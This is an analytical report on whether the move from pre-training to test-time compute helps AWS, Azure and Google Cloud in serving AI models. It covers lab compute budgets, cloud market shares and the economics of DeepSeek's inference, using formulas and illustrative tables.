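# Pre-training, Test-Time Compute and the Position of the Big Clouds in Serving AI Models

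## Pre-training, test-time compute and the companies that serve AI models

A company that develops AI language models can use more computing power to train a model before release or to produce each answer afterwards. Both improve the answers. Both also require data centres full of specialised chips, and most developers rent at least some of this capacity from cloud companies, of which Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud are the largest. Training and answering place different demands on data centres, attract different customers and give competitors different openings, so a shift from one to the other can strengthen or weaken the big clouds.

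### From pre-training to reasoning models

Language models read and write in tokens, pieces of text that are often part of a word. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict a huge body of text token by token. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, treats this predictor as the source of a model's intelligence and most other techniques as ways of using it. Researchers track pre-training by its loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Loss falls more and more slowly as spending rises. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) shows that if the avoidable part of the loss is proportional to computing power raised to the power −α, halving that part takes 2^(1/α) times the computing power. For an α of 0.1, chosen only for illustration, that is about a thousand times as much.

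Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, a scoring rule rewards the good attempts, and training makes similar attempts more likely. Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant.

Test-time compute is the computing power that a trained model uses while it answers. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or make many attempts and pick one. OpenAI brought the idea to the public with o1, which it previewed on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 improved steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking. On the 2024 AIME, a 15-problem exam for strong American high-school students, the older GPT-4o solved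 12% of problems on average. With one attempt at each problem, o1 solved 74%. It solved 83% with a consensus of 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. Going from 74% to 93% therefore took about a thousand times as much generated text. On some writing tasks, people did not prefer o1 to GPT-4o.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, followed in January 2025 with a model of the same type and published its training method. The training described in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) starts from a pre-trained base model. For each training question, the system generated 16 answers, checked by rule whether each was correct, and adjusted the model towards those that scored above the group's average. Accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The answers also grew longer as training went on, although nobody had told the model to write more. DeepSeek then added further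 stages to make the reasoning readable and released R1 as an open-weight model, which means other companies can run the trained parameters themselves under its licence.

Much of the reinforcement learning in the DeepSeek recipe consisted of generating text, which is the same work a data centre does for paying users. The training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer at first and 65,536 later. Developers usually count this work as research compute, along with experiments and other training runs. Only OpenAI's and Anthropic's own accounts would show how they split their budgets between research compute and users' requests.

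Each extra attempt helps less than the one before. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, and its attempts are independent, ten attempts contain a correct answer about 65% of the time, 22 attempts about 90%, and 44 attempts about 99%. The correct answer must then be identified, and Zhao and Ren count that checking as a separate cost on every attempt. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a larger base model improves every future answer but requires a large payment in advance, whereas extra thinking improves only the current answer but can be used where it is worth most.

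### Who serves models, and how a cloud earns from it

Running a finished model to answer users' requests is called serving, or inference. Four kinds of company do it:

- Hyperscalers are the very large general cloud companies: AWS, Azure and Google Cloud. They sell storage, databases and ordinary computing alongside AI.
- Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Nscale and Lambda, mainly rent out AI chips. CoreWeave's revenue reached $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.37 billion a year earlier, according to trend's *CoreWeave übertrifft Umsatzprognosen deutlich* (2026). AWS took in $46 billion in the same quarter.
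- Independent hosts, such as Together, Fireworks and Baseten, serve other developers' open-weight models for a price per token.
- Labs, the companies that develop leading models, also sell access to them directly. OpenAI and Anthropic both do.

These categories overlap. Google is a hyperscaler with its own lab. An independent host may rent its chips from a neocloud or a hyperscaler, and the money for a single answer can pass through three companies.

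A hyperscaler has three ways to earn some of it: renting out chips, selling the output of another firm's model, and selling the output of its own. Chip rental means selling access to AI chips by the hour or under multi-year contracts, whatever the customer runs on them. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Growth Rate Rises Again in Q3* reports that this was growing by more than 200% a year across the industry in late 2025. The largest deals are often minimum-payment contracts, which charge the customer a fixed sum whether or not it uses the capacity. A cloud's backlog is the revenue from signed contracts that it has not yet earned. At the end of September 2026, each hyperscaler had a backlog above $560 billion, according to *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* (Sean, 2026), although Microsoft's figure includes all its commercial business.

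In token sales, the customer pays for a model's output by the token and does not manage the chips. The model may be the cloud provider's own, such as Amazon's Nova or Google's Gemini, or it may come from another firm. Amazon's Bedrock service sold Anthropic's Claude and 18 managed open-weight models in late 2025, according to Computer Weekly, which cited the research firm Omdia. Microsoft's platform has more than 11,000 models and 80,000 customers, according to an Omdia release on Business Wire. Google offers Gemini in the same catalogue as the Chinese open-weight models Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2, according to IT-Online.

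A cloud that rents out chips can earn the same money whether the tenant uses them to train models or to serve them. When it sells Claude, it has to share the revenue with Anthropic. It may not have to pay the developer of an open-weight model, but every rival can offer the same model. When a cloud sells its own model, it keeps all the revenue but must also pay for the training.

### The cost of one answer

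A simple formula connects the two kinds of spending:

cost of one answer = F/N + cT

F is the cost of training the model, N the number of answers it gives over its lifetime, c the price of generating one token, and T the number of tokens in an answer, including any reasoning. Zhao and Ren also treat lifetime computing cost as a one-time training cost plus a serving cost proportional to the tokens produced. Dividing this total by N gives the formula.

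Suppose, using invented figures, that training costs $500 million, the model gives 100 billion answers, and tokens cost $2 per million. Each answer then carries half a cent of training cost, however long it is.

| Tokens per answer | Training cost per answer | Serving cost per answer | Training as share of cost | Lifetime serving bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.5 cents | 0.1 cents | 83% | $100 million |
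| 2,500 | 0.5 cents | 0.5 cents | 50% | $500 million |
| 20,000 | 0.5 cents | 4 cents | 11% | $4 billion |

Training falls from 83% of the cost to 11% because the cost of serving grows forty-fold while the cost of training stays the same. A shrinking training share is therefore not evidence that a lab has cut its training.

Long answers can even justify more training. A lab can often match a large model's quality with a smaller one trained on more text, which costs more to train but less to run. Zhao and Ren calculate the break-even volume by dividing the extra training cost by the saving per token. If the extra training costs $100 million and saves 50 cents per million tokens (again, invented figures), the lab breaks even at 200 trillion tokens. With 500-token answers, the model in the table produces only 50 trillion tokens in its lifetime, so the lab loses money on the change. With 20,000-token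 answers, the model produces 2,000 trillion tokens and the lab saves $1 billion in running costs. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) adds another reason for models that make repeated attempts, which is that a model half the size gets twice as many tries on a fixed budget.

The formula adds up costs but leaves out who receives the money, so it doesn't yet settle who gains. A lab may pay the $500 million for training, or the $4 billion for serving, to a hyperscaler, a neocloud, or a chip maker that supplies the lab's own data centre. If the three hyperscalers collect 80% of all training money, and half of the serving money while answers are short, they take $450 million out of $600 million, or 75%. If answers then lengthen to 20,000 tokens and smaller competitors push the hyperscalers' share of serving down to 30%, the hyperscalers' revenue more than triples to $1.6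 billion out of $4.5 billion, although their share of the total falls by about half, to 36%.

### Arguments on both sides

The case that pre-training favours the hyperscalers rests on capital. A leading pre-training run needs a giant cluster of chips working together, and somebody has to pay for it before it earns anything. According to figures collected by Sean, Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent, together reported about $174 billion of capital spending across their whole businesses in the third quarter of 2026. They can pay for data centres out of operating cash, while CoreWeave has to borrow or ask its customers for money in advance. *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) put CoreWeave's interest bill for the quarter at $846 million, close to a quarter of its revenue.

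But very few labs can fill such a cluster, which gives those labs bargaining power. A cloud that builds for one tenant stands to lose a lot if the tenant leaves, while a lab courted by several clouds can ask for low prices, investment or priority on new chips. The lab's bargaining power also depends on how much spare capacity the clouds have. In October 2026 they had little, since all three hyperscalers reported that they could not add capacity as fast as customers signed for it. The terms labs negotiate during this shortage may therefore be a poor guide to what they can get after it ends.

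In serving, by contrast, most requests are independent of one another, so a cloud can spread them over many sites and sell to thousands of businesses, none of which has a leading lab's leverage. Many of those businesses already keep their data and software with a hyperscaler. Longer answers also make cheap tokens more valuable, and each hyperscaler, unlike the neoclouds, designs a custom chip for its own data centres: Trainium at Amazon, Maia at Microsoft and the TPU at Google. So far, hyperscalers have used these chips more to supplement their purchases from Nvidia, the dominant AI chip maker, than to replace them. Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, puts hyperscalers' purchases from Nvidia at $60.1 billion in a single quarter, compared with $47.5 billion for neoclouds and labs.

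The same features let smaller companies enter the market. A company that hosts an open-weight model needs enough chips to run it well, but it doesn't have to pay for pre-training. DeepSeek's own figures show most clearly how many chips and how much engineering a large reasoning model requires. Channel Dive reports that Forrester analyst Lee Sustar sees neoclouds eroding the hyperscalers' dominance in AI, and that Synergy expects neocloud revenue to approach $180 billion a year by 2030. Neoclouds also rent out chips for training, so that forecast is weaker evidence about serving than it looks.

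In early 2025, soon after DeepSeek's release, Pashootan Vaezipoor and colleagues at the investment firm Georgian set out in VentureBeat what they thought the turn to test-time compute would do to the industry. Four of their forecasts bear directly on the clouds:

- Reliability would become an advantage for clouds. Business customers already struggled with uneven response times and limits on how many requests they could send, and longer reasoning would make both worse. A cloud that could guarantee good service would stand out.
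- Cheaper models would raise total cloud spending. This is the Jevons paradox, the historical observation that more efficient use of a resource can increase consumption of it.
- Specialised chips would gain ground on general-purpose graphics processors, because serving rewards fast responses more than training does.
- Pre-trained models would protect their makers less, if newcomers could match them at a fraction of the reported cost.

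The Georgian team hedged all four claims and attached no dates or amounts, so evidence can support or undermine them but hardly refute them. Their starting premise, that labs were running out of fresh public text and that pre-training was slowing as a result, has held up worst. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 OpenAI models, tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code, and found that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Both better methods and bigger clusters can lower loss, so the result does not show how much more OpenAI spent on chips. It does rule out the simple account that pre-training stalled and test-time compute took over.

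Progress outside pre-training has also been large. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated in November 2026 that open-weight reasoning models built on base models of equal quality still improve about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. It is uncertain whether this holds for the leading labs' closed models. The clouds can realistically expect both kinds of spending to grow, in proportions that differ from lab to lab.

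### What counts as being favoured

A hyperscaler can do well in one respect and badly in another, so it helps to keep three measures apart.

The hyperscalers' share of serving revenue is the part of customers' spending on running models that goes to them, through chip rental or token sales. If a cloud sells $100 of a lab's tokens and passes $70 to the lab, it may report revenue of $100 or $30, depending on the contract and the accounting rules. Adding the lab's $70 to the cloud's $100 would count that $70 twice.

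Profit margin is the share of serving revenue left after the cloud has paid for chips, buildings, power and any share owed to a lab. Published margins cover far more than serving. According to Sean's figures, AWS had an operating margin of 38.7% in the third quarter of 2026 and Google Cloud had 36.2%. Microsoft doesn't publish a margin for Azure.

A cloud's bargaining power over the labs is its ability to get better terms from them than it could if they had good alternatives. No single number measures it, but there are signs of it in the contracts: who commits to a minimum payment, who may buy or sell elsewhere, who invests in whom, and what either side would lose by walking away.

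Synergy's estimate of the whole cloud market is the nearest thing to a common measure for comparing the companies. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Synergy put the market at $168 billion for July to September 2026, 55% more than a year before.

| Company | July–September 2025 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | 29% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% |
| Google Cloud | 13% | 16% |

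The three together hold 61% of the market. A year earlier, Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put their share at 63%, after two years of slow gains. Rounding could explain some of the drop, but newcomers have also taken some business. SpaceX, which bought the lab xAI in 2026, has 3% of the market, and CoreWeave and Anthropic have 2% each. Even so, the hyperscalers' combined revenue in this market rose by roughly half, from about $67 billion to about $102 billion.

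These percentages are a poor guide to AI model serving alone. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Infrastructure Services* programme covers rented computing, software platforms and privately hosted clouds. Generative AI is only part of the total, which includes a company's payroll database as well as its chatbot. The figures also depend on definitions. For the third quarter of 2025, Omdia gave Microsoft 22% and Google 11%, while Synergy gave them 20% and 13%. The estimates for each company differ by two percentage points, twice the change in Microsoft's share over the following year.

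## OpenAI and Anthropic: how far compute moved from training to serving

The idea that spending would move from training to serving assumes that compute used in serving can replace compute used in training, so that a lab could train a smaller model and let it work longer on each answer. Snell, Lee and colleagues tested this in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* in August 2024, a month before OpenAI previewed o1.

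### When longer answers can replace a larger model

The researchers, at UC Berkeley and Google DeepMind, tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 model on 500 problems from MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition mathematics. They gave the model extra computing power in two ways. In some runs, it repeatedly revised its own answer. The researchers fine-tuned it to do this because prompting alone did not produce useful revisions. In other runs, it wrote many partial solutions while a second model scored each step, and the search continued from the most promising ones.

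They also sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty, according to how often the model solved each one in 2,048 attempts. Easy problems gained most from revision, while hard ones often needed a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts. Choosing the method by difficulty took up to four times less computing than generating many answers and picking the best, for the same accuracy. Without a safeguard, revision turned about 38% of the model's correct answers back into wrong ones.

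The comparison that matters here was with a model about 14 times larger that answered each problem once. To make it fair, Snell and colleagues gave both sides the same total amount of arithmetic. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of training text, and generating a token takes roughly two per parameter. A model M times as large therefore costs M times as much both to train and to run. If the lab keeps the small model and spends the whole difference on longer answers, it can multiply the small model's serving compute by

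k = M + 3(M − 1)/R

where R is the number of tokens the model generates in use divided by the number it read in pre-training. For M = 14, the three values of R in the experiment give these allowances:

| Tokens generated per token of pre-training (R) | Extra serving compute for the small model (k) |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | about 258 times |
| 0.79 | about 63 times |
| 22 | about 16 times |

Most of the allowance in the top row comes from training compute that the small model did not need. The more answers a lab serves, the less of that compute it can spend on each one.

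On easy and medium problems, and where R was below one, the small model with more time generally beat the large one. The large model usually won on the hardest problems, where extra time helped very little, and it also won on harder problems when R was 22. So the labs with the most users, whose serving bills are the largest, have the strongest reason to pre-train a bigger model. Snell and colleagues still thought their results hinted at a future with less computing in pre-training and more in answering.

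Several choices in the experiment favoured the small model. The researchers gave the large model no extra thinking time, and they didn't count the compute used for the 2,048 attempts that measured each problem's difficulty. They also increased the large model's size without training it on more text, which is not the most efficient use of a bigger training budget. However, their methods predate the reinforcement learning behind o1 and R1, which teaches a model to reason at length, so the poor returns on hard problems reflect the techniques of mid-2024 better than those of 2026.

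### What the two labs spent

If labs had moved compute from training to serving on a large scale, their budgets should show research compute shrinking relative to serving. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. About $480 million of that, or 9.6%, went to final training runs, which cover every stage of training, from pre-training onward, for released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments, generated training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Epoch AI, the research group that published these estimates, put OpenAI's serving costs for the year at about $2 billion, so final training runs made up about 7% of the company's total compute spending.

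Even if OpenAI had cancelled every final training run in 2024, it would have freed less than a quarter of what it spent on serving. Research cost more than those runs, and a lab that wants better reasoning still has to do research.

Two smaller Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish their accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 22.6% of research compute at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, with wide margins of error. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax spent only $38 million on serving in the first nine months of 2025, compared with $142 million on research compute, and Z.ai spent $9 million and $183 million in the first half of that year. Both companies had far fewer users than OpenAI, so their accounts are weak evidence of how a mature lab divides its compute.

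Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on serving in 2025. Both estimates are based on reporting by The Information, a technology news site. The $4.1 billion is what Anthropic reportedly spent on training its models, all of which Epoch counts as research compute. Epoch derived the $2.7 billion from a reported gross margin of 40%, taking the other 60% of a projected $4.5 billion in revenue as the cost of serving. The revenue projection was an optimistic one made by the company in December 2025, and Epoch calls its Anthropic estimates somewhat speculative.

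Anthropic's prospectus for its share offering, filed in October 2026, gives a firmer total. The company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Revenue rose from $1.163 billion to $16.286 billion over the same period.

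How that total was divided is harder to establish. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026, in Fortune) gives $2.4 billion as the cost of revenue for the tokens Anthropic served to customers in those six months, and $9.7 billion as computing and infrastructure costs for research and development. The second number is larger than the whole computing bill, so it cannot be research compute alone. It may be Anthropic's entire research and development expense, including salaries and share awards. The company's operating costs, about $17 billion, are large enough to include an item of that size.

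Subtracting the $2.4 billion from the filing's total gives a better estimate of about $6.5 billion for everything other than serving customers. If Anthropic uses the usual accounting categories, this remainder is mostly research compute, but it could also include compute for serving free Claude users. Cost of revenue often includes items other than computing, such as payment fees.

| Lab and period | Research compute | Serving | Serving as share of the two |
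|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $2 billion | 29% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | about $6.5 billion, by subtraction | $2.4 billion | 27% |

Comparing 2025 with 2026 in this table mixes a news report with a filing, but comparing the first halves of the two years avoids most of that problem. Kahn reports that the cost of serving customers rose 135% in a year, which implies about $1.0 billion in the first half of 2025, or 44% of the computing bill. Over the following year, the serving cost grew 2.4-fold and the rest of the bill grew about five-fold. Serving could have kept its 44% share only if about $1.5 billion of the rest in the first half of 2026 went to answering users and was not counted in Anthropic's cost of revenue. That is possible, but it would still mean that serving's share had not grown.

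A company's serving bill can be low even when people use its models heavily. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold while the cost of serving its models little more than doubled, so the cost per dollar of revenue fell from about 88 cents to 15. Lower costs per token, higher prices and better use of the chips could all have contributed.

In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You estimates Anthropic's total compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the previous two quarters combined and up from $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year, and Epoch AI reports that the company has committed to spending roughly $50 billion on compute in 2026.

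The table covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, but Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI computing power is probably outside the leading labs. A hyperscaler's other customers, who build on finished models and rarely train their own, may spend nearly all their AI budgets on serving.

### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

The budgets divide computing by who pays for it, not by what the chips do. The difference is clearest in reinforcement learning, because much of it, as in DeepSeek's training of R1, consists of generating text that no customer pays for.

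Under the arithmetic in Snell's experiment, a model uses about two operations per parameter to write a token and about six to learn from it, so writing accounts for a quarter of the operations if the model learns from each token once. Writing takes a larger share of the time, because a chip that writes text one token at a time spends much of that time waiting for data from memory. If chips perform less than a third as many operations per second when writing as when learning, writing takes more than half of the chip time. Denain and Wu call reinforcement learning inference-heavy for this reason, and assume in their cost estimates that it uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does. The model's attempts are also mostly independent of one another, so the chips that write them don't need to be as tightly connected as in a large pre-training run, although the learning step still has to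 collect the results and send out updated parameters.

Besides running models for reinforcement learning, a lab runs them to write training data and to test new versions. Its researchers also write code with agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had been doubling roughly every month. If OpenAI counts this use as a research cost, as seems likely, a growing part of its research compute goes to serving its own staff.

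The agents also create a demand for experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to research labour, including work done by AI, raised to the power 0.55 times research compute raised to the power 0.45. Doubling labour alone raises progress by about 46%, because the extra ideas have to wait for chips, while doubling both inputs doubles progress. A lab whose researchers become twice as productive therefore has a strong incentive to buy more research compute. The exponents are a modelling choice, but Tadepalli argues that the conclusion doesn't depend on this equation. This incentive would help explain why Anthropic's non-serving compute grew faster than its serving costs in a year when customers were buying 14 times as much.

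### Capability since the arrival of reasoning models

Spending patterns matter more because test-time compute was a large technical improvement, or at least arrived together with one. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Ivanov cites its estimate that the best models have been gaining 16.6 points a year. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments opened in 2024, that this rate roughly doubled around mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, which implies an earlier pace of about 8 points a year. Individual scores fit the faster rate reasonably well. Epoch AI's leading score rose from 144.6 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 to 158.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro a little over 11 months later.

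It is hard to tell how much of this came from test-time compute itself because, according to Epoch AI, labs began to use more computing per answer, expanded reinforcement learning and taught models to write out their reasoning within the same few months. Epoch analysed four measures and found no acceleration in one, which it built from the WeirdML V2 benchmark. That benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no access to outside tools. Epoch suggests that labs had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. If so, the gains depended on what labs had trained the models to do, and letting any model think for longer would not have produced them.

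The timing at individual labs supports a similar reading. According to nostalgebraist, the 2024 speed-up came almost entirely from OpenAI, whose models held most of the top scores for a while. Anthropic's pace of improvement did not change then, but it roughly doubled in late 2025. Many people attribute this second speed-up to AI agents helping Anthropic's researchers. nostalgebraist asks whether it was simply large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, arriving a year later than at OpenAI. The data for a single lab are too sparse to clearly prove either explanation, but both involve research compute that generates a great deal of text.

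*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models with about the same pre-training loss, GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3. GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability measure and o3 scored 149. Lorica attributes much of the 22-point gain to reinforcement learning. If the recent rate of 16.6 points a year is on the same scale, the gain equals about 16 months of progress at the frontier, achieved without a better base model.

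Meanwhile the chips became much better at running such models. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, combines chip sales data with an index of how well each chip performs at serving agents. The world's capacity for this work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity, measured in the 8-bit arithmetic common in AI, grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of raw computing capacity could thus support about 1.8 times as much agent work as before.

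This measures what the installed chips could do if they all served agents, but many of them were training models instead. Agents would have had to do 4.6 times as much work as a year earlier to occupy the same fraction of the world's chips. For serving to be taking over data centres, demand must have grown by more than that. If demand only tripled, serving would have needed a smaller fraction of the chips.

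### The return of pre-training gains

Until 2026 it was at least plausible that the leading labs had got most of what they could from pre-training, and OpenAI's own figures support that view. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity (another name for pre-training loss, where lower is better) of about 0.99 on the company's test set, and GPT-4 about 0.91. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 came almost three years after GPT-4 but used a base model that scored little better. Apart from the unusually large GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from reasoning and other later stages of training.

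The improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. At METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, Cotra, Denain and a colleague plotted the loss of OpenAI's models against their release dates and fitted two straight lines joined at a breakpoint. The best fit put the break in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, or about seven times as fast. METR left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit, so the steeper slope does not depend on it.

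The first line falls by about 0.07 over the slow period, which lasts a little more than three years. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, in the first few months of that period, was about 0.08. The slow period is therefore more like one early drop followed by a long plateau than steady progress. The second line falls by about 0.12 between February and November 2026, more than the first line falls over its whole length.

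Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the data as rare confirmation from a closed lab that bigger and better pre-training still pays. There are some reasons for caution about the size of the change:

- OpenAI changed the way it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and loss per token depends on the split. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. The change came in 2024, so it is more likely to distort the plateau than the fall in 2026.
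- OpenAI admits that its test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement.
- The test set consists of code, and critics objected that recent models train on more code than older ones did. Ivanov computed the loss of 19 open-weight reasoning models' base models on code, web pages and miscellaneous text, and found that the three sets of results agreed closely. This weakens the objection, although those models are not OpenAI's.

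Anthropic's loss has also fallen over time, according to the curve Kaplan published on 4 December 2026. Both companies are therefore improving their base models, even if the sudden break is unique to OpenAI.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pre-training for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power in quick succession. On this account, the steep line reflects OpenAI catching up, and it should become shallower once the backlog of ideas runs out. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described the base model of that period, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming together. METR's calculation cannot distinguish a catch-up from a lasting acceleration, because both would produce a sharp bend followed by a few quickly improving models. Pachocki expects further advances and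 thinks AI could help produce a wave of them as soon as 2027.

Whichever account is right, the plateau is poor evidence that OpenAI had lost interest in pre-training. If gw is correct, the company wanted to spend more on it but couldn't do so usefully.

Better base models have not produced an equally sharp change in the trend of broad capability measures. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation from METR's researchers, published on 5 December, that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A base model may improve quickly while its ability to benefit from long reasoning improves at a different pace, and a capability score reflects both. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note. If it holds, the trade-off that Snell and colleagues measured between training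 and thinking time changes with each new model, so a lab cannot calculate it once and plan its data centres around it.

### Replacement or addition

The evidence favours the view that test-time compute has added to training rather than replaced it. If it had replaced training, labs would have held back on training because they no longer needed it, but Anthropic's total research compute has grown several-fold since reasoning models arrived. None of the budgets lists pre-training separately, so a lab could have cut it while expanding reinforcement learning. The falling loss at both labs makes that unlikely for 2026. It is harder to rule out for OpenAI between 2023 and 2025, when nearly all the improvement came from reasoning and the base models stagnated.

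Ivanov estimates that open-weight models still improve about half as fast without better base models. At fixed base-model quality, they gain 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. A lab that gave up either better base models or the other improvements would fall behind competitors that used both.

Pre-training and reinforcement learning can still compete for additional spending. According to Lorica, Anthropic warned that a limit on pre-training would give labs an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning. Labs could use many of the same chips for this, so little would change for the cloud provider that rents them out.

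A shift in compute from research to serving customers would matter more to a hyperscaler, but Anthropic's accounts suggest the opposite. Roughly $6.5 billion of its $8.9 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026 fell outside the cost of serving customers. A cloud could win or lose that business without much change in its share of serving revenue, but the business does affect bargaining power because research is easier to move than a live service. A lab can send a batch of reinforcement-learning attempts to whichever supplier has spare chips, and starting an experiment a week late does less harm than an outage for paying customers.

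## DeepSeek: what it costs to serve a reasoning model

The accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic give the total cost of serving, but not the cost of a single answer or how large a company has to be to produce one cheaply. DeepSeek published enough about its service in early 2025 to estimate both. Longer answers favour the hyperscalers if serving a reasoning model efficiently takes a huge fleet of chips, but if a hundred chips are enough, longer answers help anyone who can rent that many.

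### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A model reads the whole prompt at once, a stage called prefill, and then writes its answer one token at a time, a stage called decode. During prefill, the chip works on thousands of tokens in parallel, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. Most of those units are idle during decode, because each new token depends on the one before it and the chip has to load the model's weights (the parameters set in training) from memory again for every token. Nvidia's H100, the chip used for most of the 2025 figures below, has 80 GB of memory and needs about 24 milliseconds to read all of it.

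Hosts deal with this by batching: the chip loads the weights once and uses them to write the next token of many users' answers. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, begins with the simplest case, a model that fits on one chip:

time per step = the larger of (size of weights ÷ memory speed) and (2 × parameters × batch size ÷ arithmetic speed)

The cost follows from how many tokens the chip writes in an hour:

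cost per token = hourly cost of the chip ÷ tokens written per hour

Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each and runs on an H100 that costs $2 an hour. At the chip's ideal speeds, the two formulas give these results:

| Users in the batch | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 47 | $12 |
| 30 | 47 | 1,400 | $0.39 |
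| 300 | 47 | 14,100 | $0.04 |
| 600 | 24 | 14,300 | $0.04 |

Up to about 300 users, increasing the batch size lowers the cost per user proportionally without making anyone wait longer. Beyond that, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, so a bigger batch slows everyone down without lowering the cost per user any further. A host with more traffic is better off starting a second copy of the model.

The chip costs the same per hour whether or not requests arrive. If a deployment generates tokens for 20 cents per million at full load, they cost 40 cents per million at an average load of 50% and $2 at 10%.

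In practice, memory usually runs out first. The chip stores intermediate results for each token so far, known as the KV cache or stored context, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the conversation at every step. The 70 GB of weights in the example leave only 10 GB for this cache. Erdil calculates that Mistral Large 2, a conventional model with 123 billion parameters, stores about 360 KB per token. At that rate, 10 GB holds about 28,000 tokens, or 93 for each of 300 users.

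Reasoning makes the shortage worse because the model adds its chain of thought to the stored context as it writes. One user with 20,000 stored tokens takes up as much memory as ten users with 2,000 each. DeepSeek had designed V3, the base model for R1, to compress the stored context. Erdil puts V3's stored context at about 60 KB per token, a sixth of Mistral's.

### Spreading a model over many chips

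V3 and R1 each have 671 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, that takes 671 GB, more than the 640 GB of memory in a server with eight H100s. Both are mixture-of-experts models. Most of their layers contain 256 sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to eight of them. Each token therefore uses only 37 billion parameters, which reduces the arithmetic required. But the tokens in a large batch go to different experts, so the chips still have to load nearly all the weights at every step.

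Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) explain in *InferenceX v2* how hosts spread that load. Each chip holds 32 of a layer's experts when the model runs on eight chips, but only four when it runs on 64. Holding fewer experts frees memory for stored context, so each chip can handle more users. Each time a chip loads an expert, that expert also processes tokens from all 64 chips, so each load serves eight times as many tokens as it would with eight chips.

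Splitting the experts across chips adds communication. At every mixture-of-experts layer, each chip has to send its tokens to the chips that hold the right experts and then collect the results. Some experts are also used much more than others, and all the chips must wait for the busiest chip. DeepSeek wrote software that places extra copies of the most heavily used experts on other chips. In one large test, it made text generation about 2.5 times faster. Uneven loads were still a problem in 2026, when LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* introduced two more ways to even them out.

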